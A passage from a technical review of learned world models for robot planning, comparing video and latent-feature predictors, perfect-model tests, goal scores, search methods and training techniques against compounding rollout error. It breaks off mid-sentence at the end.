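MCVD planned about as well as the better models, but it took 220 seconds per batch, so a 15-step task would take at least 55 minutes. The small FitVid could compare about twelve times as many candidates as the full one in the same time. If the two plan equally well, the full model is a poor use of computing time, even if its images look much better.

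### Scoring video models by task success

Few benchmarks have followed this approach. In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) catalogued 160 benchmarks for robots and world models and found only four that turn predictions into executed actions. Their four do not include VP², so the count is slightly low. Two of the four have results relevant to planning.

In *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a video model helps choose among plans that a policy suggests, as in generative predictive control. In one task, a simulated robot moves around a building to identify a partly hidden object. The robot was right 50% of the time without a video model and 65% with the best one. Zhang and colleagues also measured what they call controllability, which is 1 minus the LPIPS distance between the predicted view and the view the robot would really get.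 Controllability reliably predicted success, but the attractiveness of the frames did not.

A standard image score tracked success here, although it had not in VP². This is probably because the robot's actions moved its camera. If a model turns the view the wrong way, almost every pixel differs from the real image and LPIPS rises sharply. When an arm pushes a cup in front of a fixed camera, the part of the image that matters is small, so errors there affect LPIPS less.

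The benefit was much smaller for manipulation. Over four tasks with 50 trials each, a policy built on a vision-language model succeeded 44.5% of the time on its own. With off-the-shelf video generators, it succeeded 44.0% to 44.5% of the time. Generators trained further on robot demonstrations raised this to at most 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 trials than the policy alone. A weaker policy improved much more, from 24% to 44.7%, though part of that gain came from the component that judges the videos. Zhang and colleagues think contact and the arm's own motion are harder to predict than a change of view.

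In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on two-armed manipulation and averaged 16 measures of video quality into one score. Across models, this score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings of the videos but only 0.360 with success at planning. The planning correlation is very uncertain because they tested only six models as planners, and a correlation of 0.36 across six models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9.

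The six models planned poorly, succeeding 1% to 20% of the time at adjusting a bottle and 19% to 35% at ringing a bell, compared with 77% and 66% for the policy π0.5. But these models only generated a video from an instruction, and a second network, an inverse dynamics model, worked out the actions. *KineBench* (2026) criticises closed-loop benchmarks for relying on such networks, because they generalise poorly. VERA's failures with one type of video-to-action network show how much this can affect results. A low score may therefore reflect errors by the second network rather than flaws in the video.

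Shang and colleagues avoided that problem in another test. They ran five versions of π0.5, of varying quality, inside world models that respond to actions, and compared the predicted success rates with those from the simulator. The rates agreed well for CtrlWorld and less well for a version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5. Cosmos scored higher on image quality (0.45 against 0.35) but lower on the accuracy of the arm's path (0.29 against 0.48). Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the view of Hou and colleagues that consistent ranking is more informative than pixel accuracy. Both models also predicted more successes than occurred in the simulator, a kind of error that planners exploit.

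### Lower one-step error, worse plans

The mismatch can also occur in models that never predict an image, so poor image scores are not the whole explanation. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (August 2026), Singh reproduced LeWorldModel, a small latent world model, on TwoRoom, where a dot navigates between two rooms. The table compares three trained versions. It gives one-step error divided by the error from assuming that nothing moves, so a value of 1 means the model does no better than that assumption. Near goals come from 25 frames later in a recording and far goals from 100 frames later.

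| Version | One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Developers' release | 0.41 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For near goals, versions with lower prediction error succeeded more often. For far goals, the least accurate version was by far the best planner. With 50 trials per condition, the difference is too large to be chance. The two more accurate versions overshot. With 50 steps, they ended an average of 117 and 123 units from the goal, farther than random actions did (111), while the least accurate version ended 41 units away. Tripling the number of steps helped the least accurate version a lot and the others very little.

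The planner predicted the same five model steps, or 25 frames, for near and far goals, so this is not a case of errors compounding over longer rollouts. It executed each plan in full before taking a new observation, so it planned only twice in 50 steps. Singh suggests, but did not test, that a more accurate model may give the search a sharper target and lead it to choose near-maximal actions.

Context length may be a simpler explanation for the overshooting than accuracy, because the two versions that overshot received three frames of context and the other received one. Each version came from a single training run, and controlling a dot in two rooms is very different from controlling a robot hand. The study shows that choosing a model by its one-step error can give the wrong one for a distant goal, but it doesn't show how often this happens in manipulation.

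A planning score can also depend heavily on the choice of goal. Singh tested the developers' release on the same 50 starting scenes with two kinds of goal. The success rate was 84% when the goal was the frame 25 steps after the start, but 8% when it was the target stored with each recording, even though the planner then had three times as many steps.

*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) found a similar mismatch in models that learn their own description of actions from ordinary video. One group of these models planned best in the setting where its rollouts were worst in relative terms.

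### Should a model predict pixels or features?

If a planner doesn't need good images, a model could skip them and predict only features. *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* (Majumdar, 2026) gives arguments for and against this. The argument for features is that most of an image is irrelevant to the task and some of it is unpredictable, like the movement of leaves outside a window. This argument is stronger for longer plans, since predicting every pixel may be feasible for ten seconds but seems extremely hard and pointless for an hour. Majumdar puts the current limit for good robot video at 20 to 30 seconds.

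The best argument for predicting pixels is that the target is unambiguous. A network that learns to predict its own features can reach zero error by making them constant, but constant features are useless. Training methods can prevent this collapse, but they can't guarantee that the network learns the features a robot needs. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that distance between features can omit details that matter to the task. If the features don't encode how full a cup is, a planner that uses them can't distinguish a careful push from one that spills the coffee.

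Majumdar also points out that video can serve as a simulator for any policy that takes camera images, that existing vision-language models can check generated video for mistakes, and that commercial demand will keep improving video models. VP² weakens another of the essay's arguments, that video models have clear metrics to improve on. The metrics are clear, but a model that scores better on them can produce worse plans.

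Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on a real robot arm in *V-JEPA 2*. Their model, V-JEPA 2-AC, turns each camera image into a 16-by-16 grid of features and predicts the next grid from the arm's pose and a candidate action. They trained it on 62 hours of robot recordings. They compared it with Cosmos, a video diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained further on recordings from the same collection. Both systems planned one step ahead, using 10 rounds of CEM on one graphics card, and scored each plan by the distance between its predicted outcome and the goal image in the model's own features.

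| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per round | 80 | 800 |
| Time per action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick and place a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 0% | 50% |

Each percentage comes from ten trials. Pick-and-place used two intermediate goal images as well as the final one. It took 18 steps, so an attempt with Cosmos needed over an hour of planning. Cosmos took about 0.3 seconds per candidate and V-JEPA 2-AC about 0.002, making the feature model about 150 times faster.

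This is strong evidence about how much computation planning takes, but weaker evidence about prediction. V-JEPA 2-AC searched ten times as many candidates, and its features may also be better for measuring distance to a goal. The compressed codes in Cosmos are designed for reconstructing images, so a small change in the arm's position may alter them more than a dropped cup does. Assran and colleagues also had to adapt Cosmos themselves, in what they believe was the first attempt to control a robot with it. Both models predicted only a single step, so the experiment does not show which kind of rollout stays accurate for longer.

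Khorrambakht and colleagues object that the slowness comes from the size of Cosmos, not from predicting pixels. Their pixel model is a small diffusion network adapted from one for Atari games. It needs only three denoising steps per frame and runs on a desktop graphics card. They also argue that errors build up in heavily compressed features, and that turning each prediction back into a realistic image helps keep long rollouts stable. But they did not run a feature model for comparison.

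Planning with large video models still takes a lot of computation. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) compares only eight candidate plans at a time on a real two-armed robot, and it uses eight H100 data-centre GPUs to do so, one per candidate. It predicts three possible futures for each candidate and scores each future five times.

Experiments that change fewer things at once tend to favour predicting features. *Grounded World Model* (2026) compared a feature model with a video model, using the same twelve candidate plans and the same scoring network for both. The results supported predicting features, and on secondary measures the video version did about as well as a version that predicted nothing. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) used the same type of predictor throughout and changed only the compressed code it works in. Codes from networks that learn what an image contains led to better planning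 than codes from networks that learn to reproduce the image, even when the reproduction codes did as well or better on pixel accuracy.

A model may be able to get this benefit while still generating images. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) trained the compressed code to be easy to predict over time and gave the decoder access to past frames, which presumably lets it copy whatever has not changed. With the same training budget, the generated video improved, and the model's evaluations of robot policies agreed more closely with real trials. Majumdar expects video models to dominate robotics for another two or three years, but bets that within about five years feature prediction will be a critical part of robot world models, perhaps combined with video rather than replacing it.

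## Would a perfect model remove the limit?

Singh's planner overshot distant goals even with short rollouts, so compounding error can't be the only limit on planning. A planner also needs a score that favours the right outcomes and a search that finds the actions leading to them. If either fails first, better predictions won't let a robot plan further ahead. In simulation, researchers can test for this by giving the planner perfect predictions and counting the failures that remain.

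### How a perfect-model test works

A simulator can save the complete state of a scene, including velocities and contacts. For every candidate plan, the planner loads the saved state, runs the plan in the simulator and scores the outcome. It then executes the best plan as usual. Prediction error can't cause any of the remaining failures, because the planner scores each plan on its true outcome in the simulator. The search, the goal score and the horizon stay the same, so if success rises from 60% to 90%, perfect prediction accounts for the gain of 30 percentage points for this planner on this task.

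The test does not show whether the score or the search caused the remaining failures, and it does not measure prediction error at horizons the planner never used. It is also impractical on a real robot, because someone would have to put the cup back in exactly the same place hundreds of times for every decision.

Causes can also overlap. Suppose a planner fails 100 times. Only a perfect model would fix 20 of the failures, only a better search would fix 30, either would fix 40, and neither would fix the last 10. Prediction is then responsible for 60 failures according to a test with a perfect model, and the search is responsible for 70 according to a test with a better search. Each figure correctly gives the benefit of one change, but the two are not shares of a total because both include the 40 failures that either change would fix.

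Some planners use the model for more than scoring, so replacing it with a simulator changes several steps at once. In *pico-WAM* (2026), a learned policy uses predicted states to propose plans. Using the simulator only to score those proposals raised coverage, the study's measure of task completion, by 12.2 points. Using it only to generate proposals made no detectable difference. So prediction errors lowered this planner's coverage by making it worse at comparing plans.

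### Targets beyond the end of the rollout

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) most directly challenge the view that compounding error is the main limit on planning. They trained latent world models for a simulated arm that opens drawers, turns dials and moves objects. Their main model predicts features computed by V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of the video network in V-JEPA 2.

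They distinguish two lengths. The rollout length is the number of steps the model predicts for each candidate plan, which is the planning horizon $H$. The target distance, written $D$ here, is the number of steps an expert takes to get from the current state to the target. With $H$ = 5 and $D$ = 20, the planner predicts five steps towards a target that it can't expect to reach in five steps. It scores each plan by how close the prediction comes to the target at any point:

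$$\min_{1 \le k \le H}\big[\,1 - \cos(\hat z_{t+k},\; z_{\text{target}})\,\big]$$

Here $\hat z_{t+k}$ are the predicted features after $k$ steps, and the cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction.

Before using the model for control, Alrasheed and colleagues tested whether this score could be used to identify good actions. They took moments from expert demonstrations on four door and drawer tasks and compared the expert's next actions with 100 random sequences. The table gives the percentage of random sequences that scored better than the expert's, so 0 is perfect and 50 is chance.

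| Rollout length | Target 5 steps away | 10 steps away | 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 steps | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A ranking counts as reliable here if at most 10% of the random sequences beat the expert. By that standard, a five-step rollout gives reliable rankings for targets up to 10 steps away, but the tasks take an expert 16 to 53 steps. A twenty-step rollout gives reliable rankings for targets at least 20 steps away, even though its later predictions contain more accumulated error.

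Better prediction did not have the same effect. A predictor with 81 times as many parameters predicted features more accurately, but with 5-step rollouts its range was still 10 steps. Training on the model's own 5-step rollouts raised the range from 5 steps to 10, and training on rollouts of up to 20 steps raised it no further. The larger predictors might still help with long rollouts, where every model ranked the expert first against random actions and the test could not show a difference between them.

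Random sequences are also easy for the expert to beat. When the alternatives were the expert's own actions with moderate noise added, about 12% beat the expert over a twenty-step rollout. With less noise, 25% did. A long rollout can therefore be accurate enough to reject a senseless plan but not to choose between two similar ones.

In the perfect-model test, the arm attempted 16 tasks, with 20 trials each. The planner used five-step rollouts, executed one step and then planned again. Its target came from an expert demonstration of the same trial and moved ahead as the arm made progress.

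| Target distance | Simulator | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 92% | 76% |
| 20 steps | 41% | 40% |

Even when the planner used a simulator that predicted perfectly, success fell from 92% with near targets to 41% with far ones. Prediction error can't have caused that drop. Success was 16 percentage points higher with the simulator than with the learned model for near targets but hardly higher for far ones, so something other than prediction error was limiting both planners when targets were far away.

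The difference between the two columns is harder to interpret than the difference between the rows, because Alrasheed and colleagues changed both the predictions and the score. The simulator version scored plans by the true positions of the hand and the object, while the learned version compared features.

They also gave the learned model only an image of the finished task. In what they call pure imagination, the planner received only the first camera image and then continued from its own predicted states for up to 100 steps.

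| Camera images | 5-step rollout | 30-step rollout, same computation | 30-step rollout, six times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image only | 23% | – | 36% |
| New image after every step | 30% | 47% | 52% |

New images added 7 points with a five-step rollout and 16 points with a thirty-step rollout. With five steps, they corrected the planner's estimate of the arm's current position, but the planner still had to compare short plans with a distant goal. The thirty-step rollout was long enough to reach the goal, so more of the remaining failures came from errors that a new image could correct.

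### Distance is a poor measure of progress

When a task needs a detour, a planner that scores moves by their distance to the goal can reject the right first move even with perfect predictions. Replanning doesn't help, because the planner makes the same comparison and gets the same result each time. It would favour the detour if it scored moves by the number of steps still needed. After the first five steps of a 20-step route, only 15 remain, even though the distance to the goal has grown.

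Detours explain only part of the drop to 41%. Alrasheed and colleagues found that the distance to the target falls almost steadily along expert demonstrations. The larger problem may be that short plans all end about equally far from a distant target. On one task, the best score among the random candidate plans differed from the average by 40% when the target was 5 steps away, but by only 3% when it was 20 steps away. When the scores are this close, small errors in the features can change which plan the planner picks.

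In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) returned to the model that overshot its goals and directly measured the score its planner was minimising, the squared distance between features. Even 75 frames ahead, three times as far as the planner looked, the model's prediction error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. But the score hardly depended on how far the dot was from its goal. It averaged 15.9 for positions less than 20 units from the goal, 20.7 at 100 to 120 units, and 19.9 beyond 150 units. A planner could therefore improve its score by moving away from a distant goal.

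Singh then kept the trained model and replaced only the score. One replacement reads the dot's position from the features and measures straight-line distance. The other is a small network, trained on pairs of frames from the same recording, that estimates how many steps separate two images. Singh also checked how the wall between the two rooms affects each score by comparing pairs of positions on the same side of the wall with pairs the same distance apart on opposite sides.

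| Score | Extra cost for crossing the wall | Far goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Squared feature distance | −4% | 26% |
| Distance between positions | 0% | 88% |
| Estimated number of steps | +24% | 98% |

The last score predicts straight-line distance less accurately than the second but leads to better plans, presumably because it accounts for the wall. With this score, the planner reached far goals as often as near ones while still predicting only 25 frames ahead.

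This also helps explain why Singh's least accurate model was best at reaching far goals. In that version, feature distance rose steadily with true distance. The corrected version predicted better, but its feature distance was much less useful. With a better score, it overtook the older version, 98% to 80%. These results all come from the same simple task, so they show how large the effect of a bad score can be, but not how common it is.

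### Does the search find a good plan?

In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a perfect-model test on the same TwoRoom task and blamed the search instead. They replaced the learned predictor with the simulator but kept the feature-distance score and a CEM search of 30 rounds with 300 candidates each. Over 600 trials per task, the success rate fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on TwoRoom and rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on a task where an arm moves a cube.

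In 86 of 87 failed trials on TwoRoom and 127 of 139 on the cube task, the candidate set contained no successful plan at either of the two logged planning rounds. When it did contain successful plans, the score nearly always ranked one of them first.

They also prove that accurate prediction can't guarantee a successful search. Suppose a plan is a list of $m$ numbers between 0 and 1, and it works only if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of one unknown plan. Every failing plan gets the same score, so the search has no hint where to look. Each candidate then covers a ball of volume $c_m\varepsilon^m$, where $c_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions. If the unknown plan is equally likely to be anywhere, $n$ candidates and one final choice succeed with probability at most

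$$(n+1)\,c_m\,\varepsilon^m$$

For $m$ = 10, $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 and 9,000 candidates, this is about 0.2%. The formula describes a worst case, because real scores usually provide some guidance, which CEM depends on.

The score could still be at fault where no candidate plans succeeded. Where there were any successful plans, they made up about 93 to 95% of the candidates, which suggests that Gao and colleagues counted them after the search had narrowed. By then the score had been selecting plans for many rounds, so a bad score could have steered the search away from good plans early on, leaving no successful ones to count.

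*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) supports this reading for TwoRoom. With plain feature distance, exact predictions lowered success by 5 to 8 points, much as in IMWM. With a score that measures distance along the region where the features of real scenes lie, exact predictions solved all 100 test problems, using the same number of candidates and rounds. A search of that size can therefore be large enough for this task with a good enough score. The learned predictor still failed on some problems with the better score, including six where the agent got stuck beside the doorway. Prediction error caused all of those failures, but its effect became visible only after the score improved.

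The cube task gives the search explanation more support. Gao and colleagues started each search from a similar case in a store of 3,000 demonstrated action sequences. With the same learned model and score, this raised success from 66% to 88%, a larger gain than perfect prediction gave. The demonstrations add information about the task, so the method does more than widen the search. However, it lowered success from 83% to 65% on a task in which an arm reaches for a target.

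### Coverage and selection

In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) examined separately whether the planner finds a good plan and whether it chooses that plan. They ran the planner with two released models from 144 starting positions per task, then executed every candidate from the last round of the search in a simulator. The table shows the results for one model, JEPA-WM. In PointMaze, a ball moves through a maze, and Wall is another two-room task. The first three percentages are for a single plan, and the last is for replanning throughout the trial.

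| Task | Candidates per plan | At least one final candidate works | Best-scoring one works | Random one works | Success with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 320 | 90% | 56% | 34% | 90% |
| PointMaze | 9,000 | 92% | 76% | 77% | 91% |
| Push-T | 320 | 26% | 18% | 2% | 36% |
| Push-T | 9,000 | 69% | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Wall | 320 | 36% | 30% | 4% | 55% |
| Wall | 9,000 | 84% | 74% | 72% | 88% |

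With 320 candidates, the main problem on Push-T and Wall was that the search rarely found a plan that worked. On PointMaze it usually found one, but the planner often picked a plan that didn't work. After the larger search, the best-scoring candidate was about as likely to work as a random one from the same set. The search had already used the score to narrow the candidates in earlier rounds, and the remaining plans were so similar that the score could hardly separate them.

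Zhang and Li also tested whether perfect predictions would improve the final choice. They ran each candidate plan, took an image of the real result and applied the same score to it. For the smaller search, they measured how much worse the chosen plan was than the best available one, as a share of the loss from choosing at random. Using real outcomes cut this loss from 61% to 6% on PointMaze, so prediction error caused most of the wrong choices there. The loss fell from 38% to 25% on Wall, but only from 58% to 53% on Push-T, the one task of the three that involves pushing an object. On Push-T, the score led to poor choices even when it was applied to the real results.

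Replanning can hide these differences. On PointMaze, success with replanning was about 90% for both search sizes, although a single plan from the smaller search worked much less often. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that the model, the score or the search works well on its own.

### Model error and search error

In November 2026, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, proposed a way to divide failures without a simulator. Let $F(M, P)$ be the failure rate of planner $P$ with model $M$. Model error is the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve using only the model, its goal score and the same amount of computation. Search error is the rest:

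$$F(M, P_0) = E_{\text{model}} + E_{\text{search}}$$

Nobody can try every planner, but any better planner $P_1$ gives a lower limit on the search error of the original one, $P_0$:

$$E_{\text{search}} \ge F(M, P_0) - F(M, P_1)$$

Yin and colleagues improved the planner with a small change to CEM. The models take actions in blocks of five, and the original planner draws all five independently. The random differences partly cancel, so the average movement in a block has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{5}$ = 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the Push-T training data. The original planner therefore rarely tries a large, sustained movement. The new planner draws one action per block and repeats it five times, which raises the standard deviation to 1.

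| Tasks | Trials | Failures, original search | Failures, changed search | Search error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 396 | 65 | 43 | 34% |
| Wall and PointMaze | 792 | 70 | 18 | 74% |
| All | 1,188 | 135 | 61 | 55% |

Search error therefore caused at least 55% of the failures in these trials, or at least 38% at 95% confidence. The size of the movements mattered most. The changed search lost its advantage when it started with a standard deviation of 0.45. Changing the predictor mattered less than changing the search. Two of the models share an encoder and differ mainly in the predictor. Their failure counts over 450 trials differed by 8, while the changed search removed 18 failures from each.

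Both categories are broader than their names suggest. "Model error" includes failures caused by the goal score, so the other 45% can't all count as prediction error. "Search error" includes model exploitation, because a different planner might have avoided the misleading plan. In one test on Push-T, a planner that executes the single best-scoring candidate did worse with repeated actions. Its plans often left the range of the training data, and by the model's own score, the typical result was four times as far from the goal as the model had predicted. A perfect model would have prevented this too. Model exploitation probably contributed little to the 55%, because the original CEM's plans stayed within the training range in the sample Yin and colleagues checked.

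*CriticJEPA* (2026) shows how search and model error combine in a simulated maze. A gradient-based planner optimized its plans for up to 90 steps. At several points during the optimization, the researchers executed the plans from the same saved states. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then stopped improving and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, so the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7. More search would not have helped this planner, even though its plans were still far from the goal.

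### Longer rollouts bring prediction error back

These results weaken the claim that compounding error sets the limit on planning, but they mostly come from short rollouts, usually five or six model steps, where compounding error should matter least. Alrasheed and colleagues note that designers keep rollouts short partly to limit the buildup of errors and partly to save computation. If designers have already shortened the horizon to avoid prediction error, a test at that horizon will find little of it. Prediction error then limits planning indirectly, because the shortened horizon leaves the target out of reach.

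Alrasheed and colleagues also varied the horizon with both kinds of model, on eight tasks with the target 20 steps away:

| Rollout length | Candidates per round | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 100 | 17% | 4% |
| 20 steps | 25 | 29% | 46% |
| 20 steps | 100 | 37% | 55% |

Longer rollouts helped both the learned model and the simulator, but the learned model gained only 29% to 39% as much and was 17 to 18 points behind at 20 steps. Compounding error would produce this pattern, though the different goal scores make the size of its effect uncertain. The scores must matter a good deal, because the simulator did worse than the learned model at five steps, which more accurate predictions can't explain.

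Prediction error can also make a better score less effective. When Singh applied the new scores to the developers' own release of the model, the position score raised success on far goals from 14% to 70%, but the step-counting network reached only 34%. The network was first trained on real images, and this model's predictions were less accurate. The network's average error was 10 frames on real images and 18 on predicted ones. Training it on predicted features as well reduced its error on them to 8 frames. The 34% success rate was measured after this additional training.

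The evidence also comes almost entirely from latent models in simulators. Alrasheed and colleagues repeated their ranking test on 2,958 recordings of a real arm and again found that five-step rollouts failed for distant targets, but no robot acted on those rankings. The clearest support for the goal-score explanation in pixel models on a real robot is still Ebert and colleagues' 2017 experiment, in which a new score used with the same video model nearly tripled progress on familiar objects.

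For video prediction, by contrast, VP² found gaps between learned models and the simulator, which suggest that a more accurate model would improve planning. If compounding error causes the gap, it should shrink at three frames and widen at thirty. But the models all predicted ten frames, so the results can't show whether it does.

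## Can training keep long video rollouts accurate?

Training can keep long rollouts sharp and stable, and it can slow the growth of error but has not stopped it. The main methods train a video model on its own imperfect frames, or on damaged copies of real ones, so that it has already trained on the kind of flawed input it receives during a rollout. Robot studies from 2026 report stable rollouts of between 11 seconds and more than 10 minutes. Most tested image quality and the ranking of robot policies. Planning is a harder test because it depends on small differences between similar actions.

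### Learning from the model's own mistakes

*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes two sources of error in a rollout. The model is imperfect even when it starts from a true state, and from the second step on, its input is also wrong because it is the model's own previous prediction.

Suppose a model draws a cup slightly too dark. The cup's true brightness is 1 in every frame, and from an input of brightness $b$ the model predicts $0.9 + w(b-1)$. In one-step training $b$ is always 1, so the model predicts 0.9 for any $w$, and the training data doesn't determine $w$. In a rollout, $w$ multiplies the error carried from each step to the next, as $L$ does in the error bound.

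| w | Brightness after step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Training the model with $w$ = 1 on its own three-step rollout, with the recorded frames as targets, gives it inputs of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 and a target of 1 each time. The best fit predicts 1 for every input, so $w$ becomes zero and the cup stops fading.

Researchers developed several versions of this idea around 2015. Oh and colleagues (2015), who predicted frames of Atari games from the player's actions, trained on the total error of several successive predictions:

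$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat I_{t+k} - I_{t+k} \rVert^2$$

Each $\hat I$ depends on the predictions before it, so training with this loss also adjusts the first prediction to improve the later ones. Talvitie (2014, 2017) and Venkatraman and colleagues (2015) instead added the model's predictions to the training inputs, paired each one with the true next state, and still trained one step at a time. Asadi and colleagues call this approach hallucination. Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, randomly gives the model either the true frame or its own prediction at each step. Training starts with only true frames, because early predictions are too poor to learn from, and gradually shifts towards predicted ones.

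In all these methods, the recorded target may be wrong for a generated input. Suppose each push moves the cup 10 pixels, from 0 to 10 to 20, and the model's first prediction puts it at 9. The next training pair has a cup at 9, a 10-pixel push and a target of 20, which teaches the model that the push moves the cup 11 pixels. Chance outcomes make this worse. If the cup slipped left in the recording but right in the model's sample, the model is trained to predict that the cup jumps across the table.

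Training on generated frames should work well against errors that no real image contains, such as fading and smearing, because restoring a faded cup is right in every scene. It is much less suited to a cup that looks perfect but stands in the wrong place, which is the error that misleads a planner. Here the model learns to move the cup to where one recording happened to have it, and that correction is not right in every scene. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to training on self-generated frames, because the recorded action no longer matches the state it acts on.

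### Adding noise to past frames

A simple way to keep the targets correct is to add a little random noise to real past frames during training instead of generating new frames. The model then cannot rely on the frames' finest details, so small flaws in its own output should affect its later predictions less. The noise doesn't move the cup, so the recorded next frame is still the correct target. However, random noise resembles only some of the model's errors, and it doesn't reproduce position errors such as a cup shifted two pixels to the left.

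In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), Wang, Syed and colleagues used this technique in a small, fast model that predicts compressed frames. They trained one model per task on about 600 recordings of a two-armed robot, which one person collected in around six hours. The models then predicted 192 steps, or 19.2 seconds, from recorded actions. Averaged over seven tasks, the squared error was 0.005, compared with 0.012 for the best of four rival models and 0.019 for Cosmos. LPIPS was 0.051, compared with 0.163 for the best rival. The models differ in many other ways, so the noise may account for only part of the gap.

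Wang and colleagues also report rollouts that stayed stable for more than 10 minutes at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card. Their real recordings last only 200 steps, or 20 seconds, so there is no real video to compare with a 10-minute rollout. Stability here means that the arm and objects keep their shape and respond to commands, but a real robot given the same commands might have left the objects in different places.

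Chen, Martí Monsó and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Forcing*, made noise on past frames part of the diffusion process itself. An ordinary video diffusion model adds the same amount of noise to every frame of a clip and learns to remove it. Diffusion Forcing draws a separate noise level $t_i$ for each frame $i$. In the version that Jeon and colleagues use, the noisy frame is

$$x^i_{t_i} = t_i\,\epsilon^i + (1 - t_i)\,x^i$$

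where $x^i$ is the clean frame and $\epsilon^i$ is random noise. A three-frame clip might get the levels 0.1, 0.4 and 1, which leaves the first frame almost clean and turns the third into pure noise. A network trained on all such mixtures can predict a new frame without first blurring the old ones, and it has practised on past frames of every quality. Every past frame in training still comes from a real recording, though.

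### Training on whole rollouts

Self Forcing (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the model generate a whole video during training, with each new frame depending on the frames it has already generated. The loss is computed on the complete video instead of by comparing each frame with a recorded one. In practice, this usually means training the model to match a second, often larger network that processes all the frames of a clip together.

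A loss on the whole video avoids the false pair with the 11-pixel push because it does not use any single recorded frame as the target. But a video can look entirely real and still show the wrong response to an action. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) also notes that colour shifts and blur remain after training removes the mismatch between real and generated inputs, so that mismatch cannot be the only source of drift.

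Jeon and colleagues compared these methods on the robot pushing videos that Ebert and colleagues released in 2017. They used each method to train the same 9.2-million-parameter network on 15-frame stretches. Each model then predicted 29 frames from one real frame and the recorded actions. The table gives the squared error on 64 test clips with a lot of motion.

| Method | Past frames in training | Time per training step | Error, frames 1–14 | Error, frames 15–29 |
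|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher Forcing | Real | 0.18 s | 0.062 | 0.119 |
| Diffusion Forcing | Real, with noise | 0.09 s | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Resampling Forcing | Real, noised and regenerated in sequence | 1.3 s | 0.062 | 0.127 |
| Self Forcing | Fully generated | 2.4 s | 0.059 | 0.125 |
| Step Forcing | Half noisy, half partly regenerated | 0.12 s | 0.051 | 0.078 |

Self Forcing was slightly better than Teacher Forcing within the length of the training clips and slightly worse beyond it. Jeon and colleagues found that Self Forcing and Resampling Forcing produced plausible videos that followed the actions less well, as expected if models learn false responses from generated inputs. The comparison is not neutral, because they developed Step Forcing and had to adapt Self Forcing to a much smaller network than the original. The number of denoising steps also varied between methods.

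Step Forcing combines real and generated inputs. It adds noise to every frame of a real clip and has the network remove part of that noise in a single step. The resulting frames contain the network's own errors, but each started from a real frame, so the cup stays close to its recorded position. The network then learns to recover the clean frames from these imperfect ones. Half of the time, the method skips the partial cleaning and uses the noisy real frames.

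Both halves are necessary. Without the network's own errors, the squared error on the later frames doubled from 0.078 to 0.159, and without the noisy real frames it rose to 0.414, far worse than any method in the table. Step Forcing also trains about 20 times faster than Self Forcing because it processes all the frames of a clip at once instead of generating them one after another.

Jeon and colleagues then applied it to a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained it on DROID, a large public collection of recordings from one type of robot arm, and had it predict 300 frames, or 20 seconds, for 256 recorded trials from other laboratories. With four denoising steps per frame, its LPIPS averaged 0.295 over three cameras, compared with 0.327 for Diffusion Forcing. The rollouts looked much closer to the recordings than they were. Their squared error was 0.022, so a typical pixel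 was off by about 15% of the full brightness range.

### Rewarding the better continuation

Another approach lets the model generate several continuations and reinforces the best. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) applied this to Ctrl-World, an existing robot video model that generates five frames at a time for two fixed cameras and one on the wrist. Each round of training starts from a real observation. The model generates between zero and nine clips in a row, so the error in its history ranges from none to a great deal. It then generates 16 alternative continuations from that point.

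A reward $R$ measures how closely each continuation matches the recorded video, using LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR. The method then compares the 16 rewards with one another:

$$A = \frac{R - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}, \qquad r = \frac{1 + \mathrm{clip}(A, -1, 1)}{2}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. A continuation one standard deviation above average gets $r$ = 1, an average one gets 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation below average gets 0. The loss is

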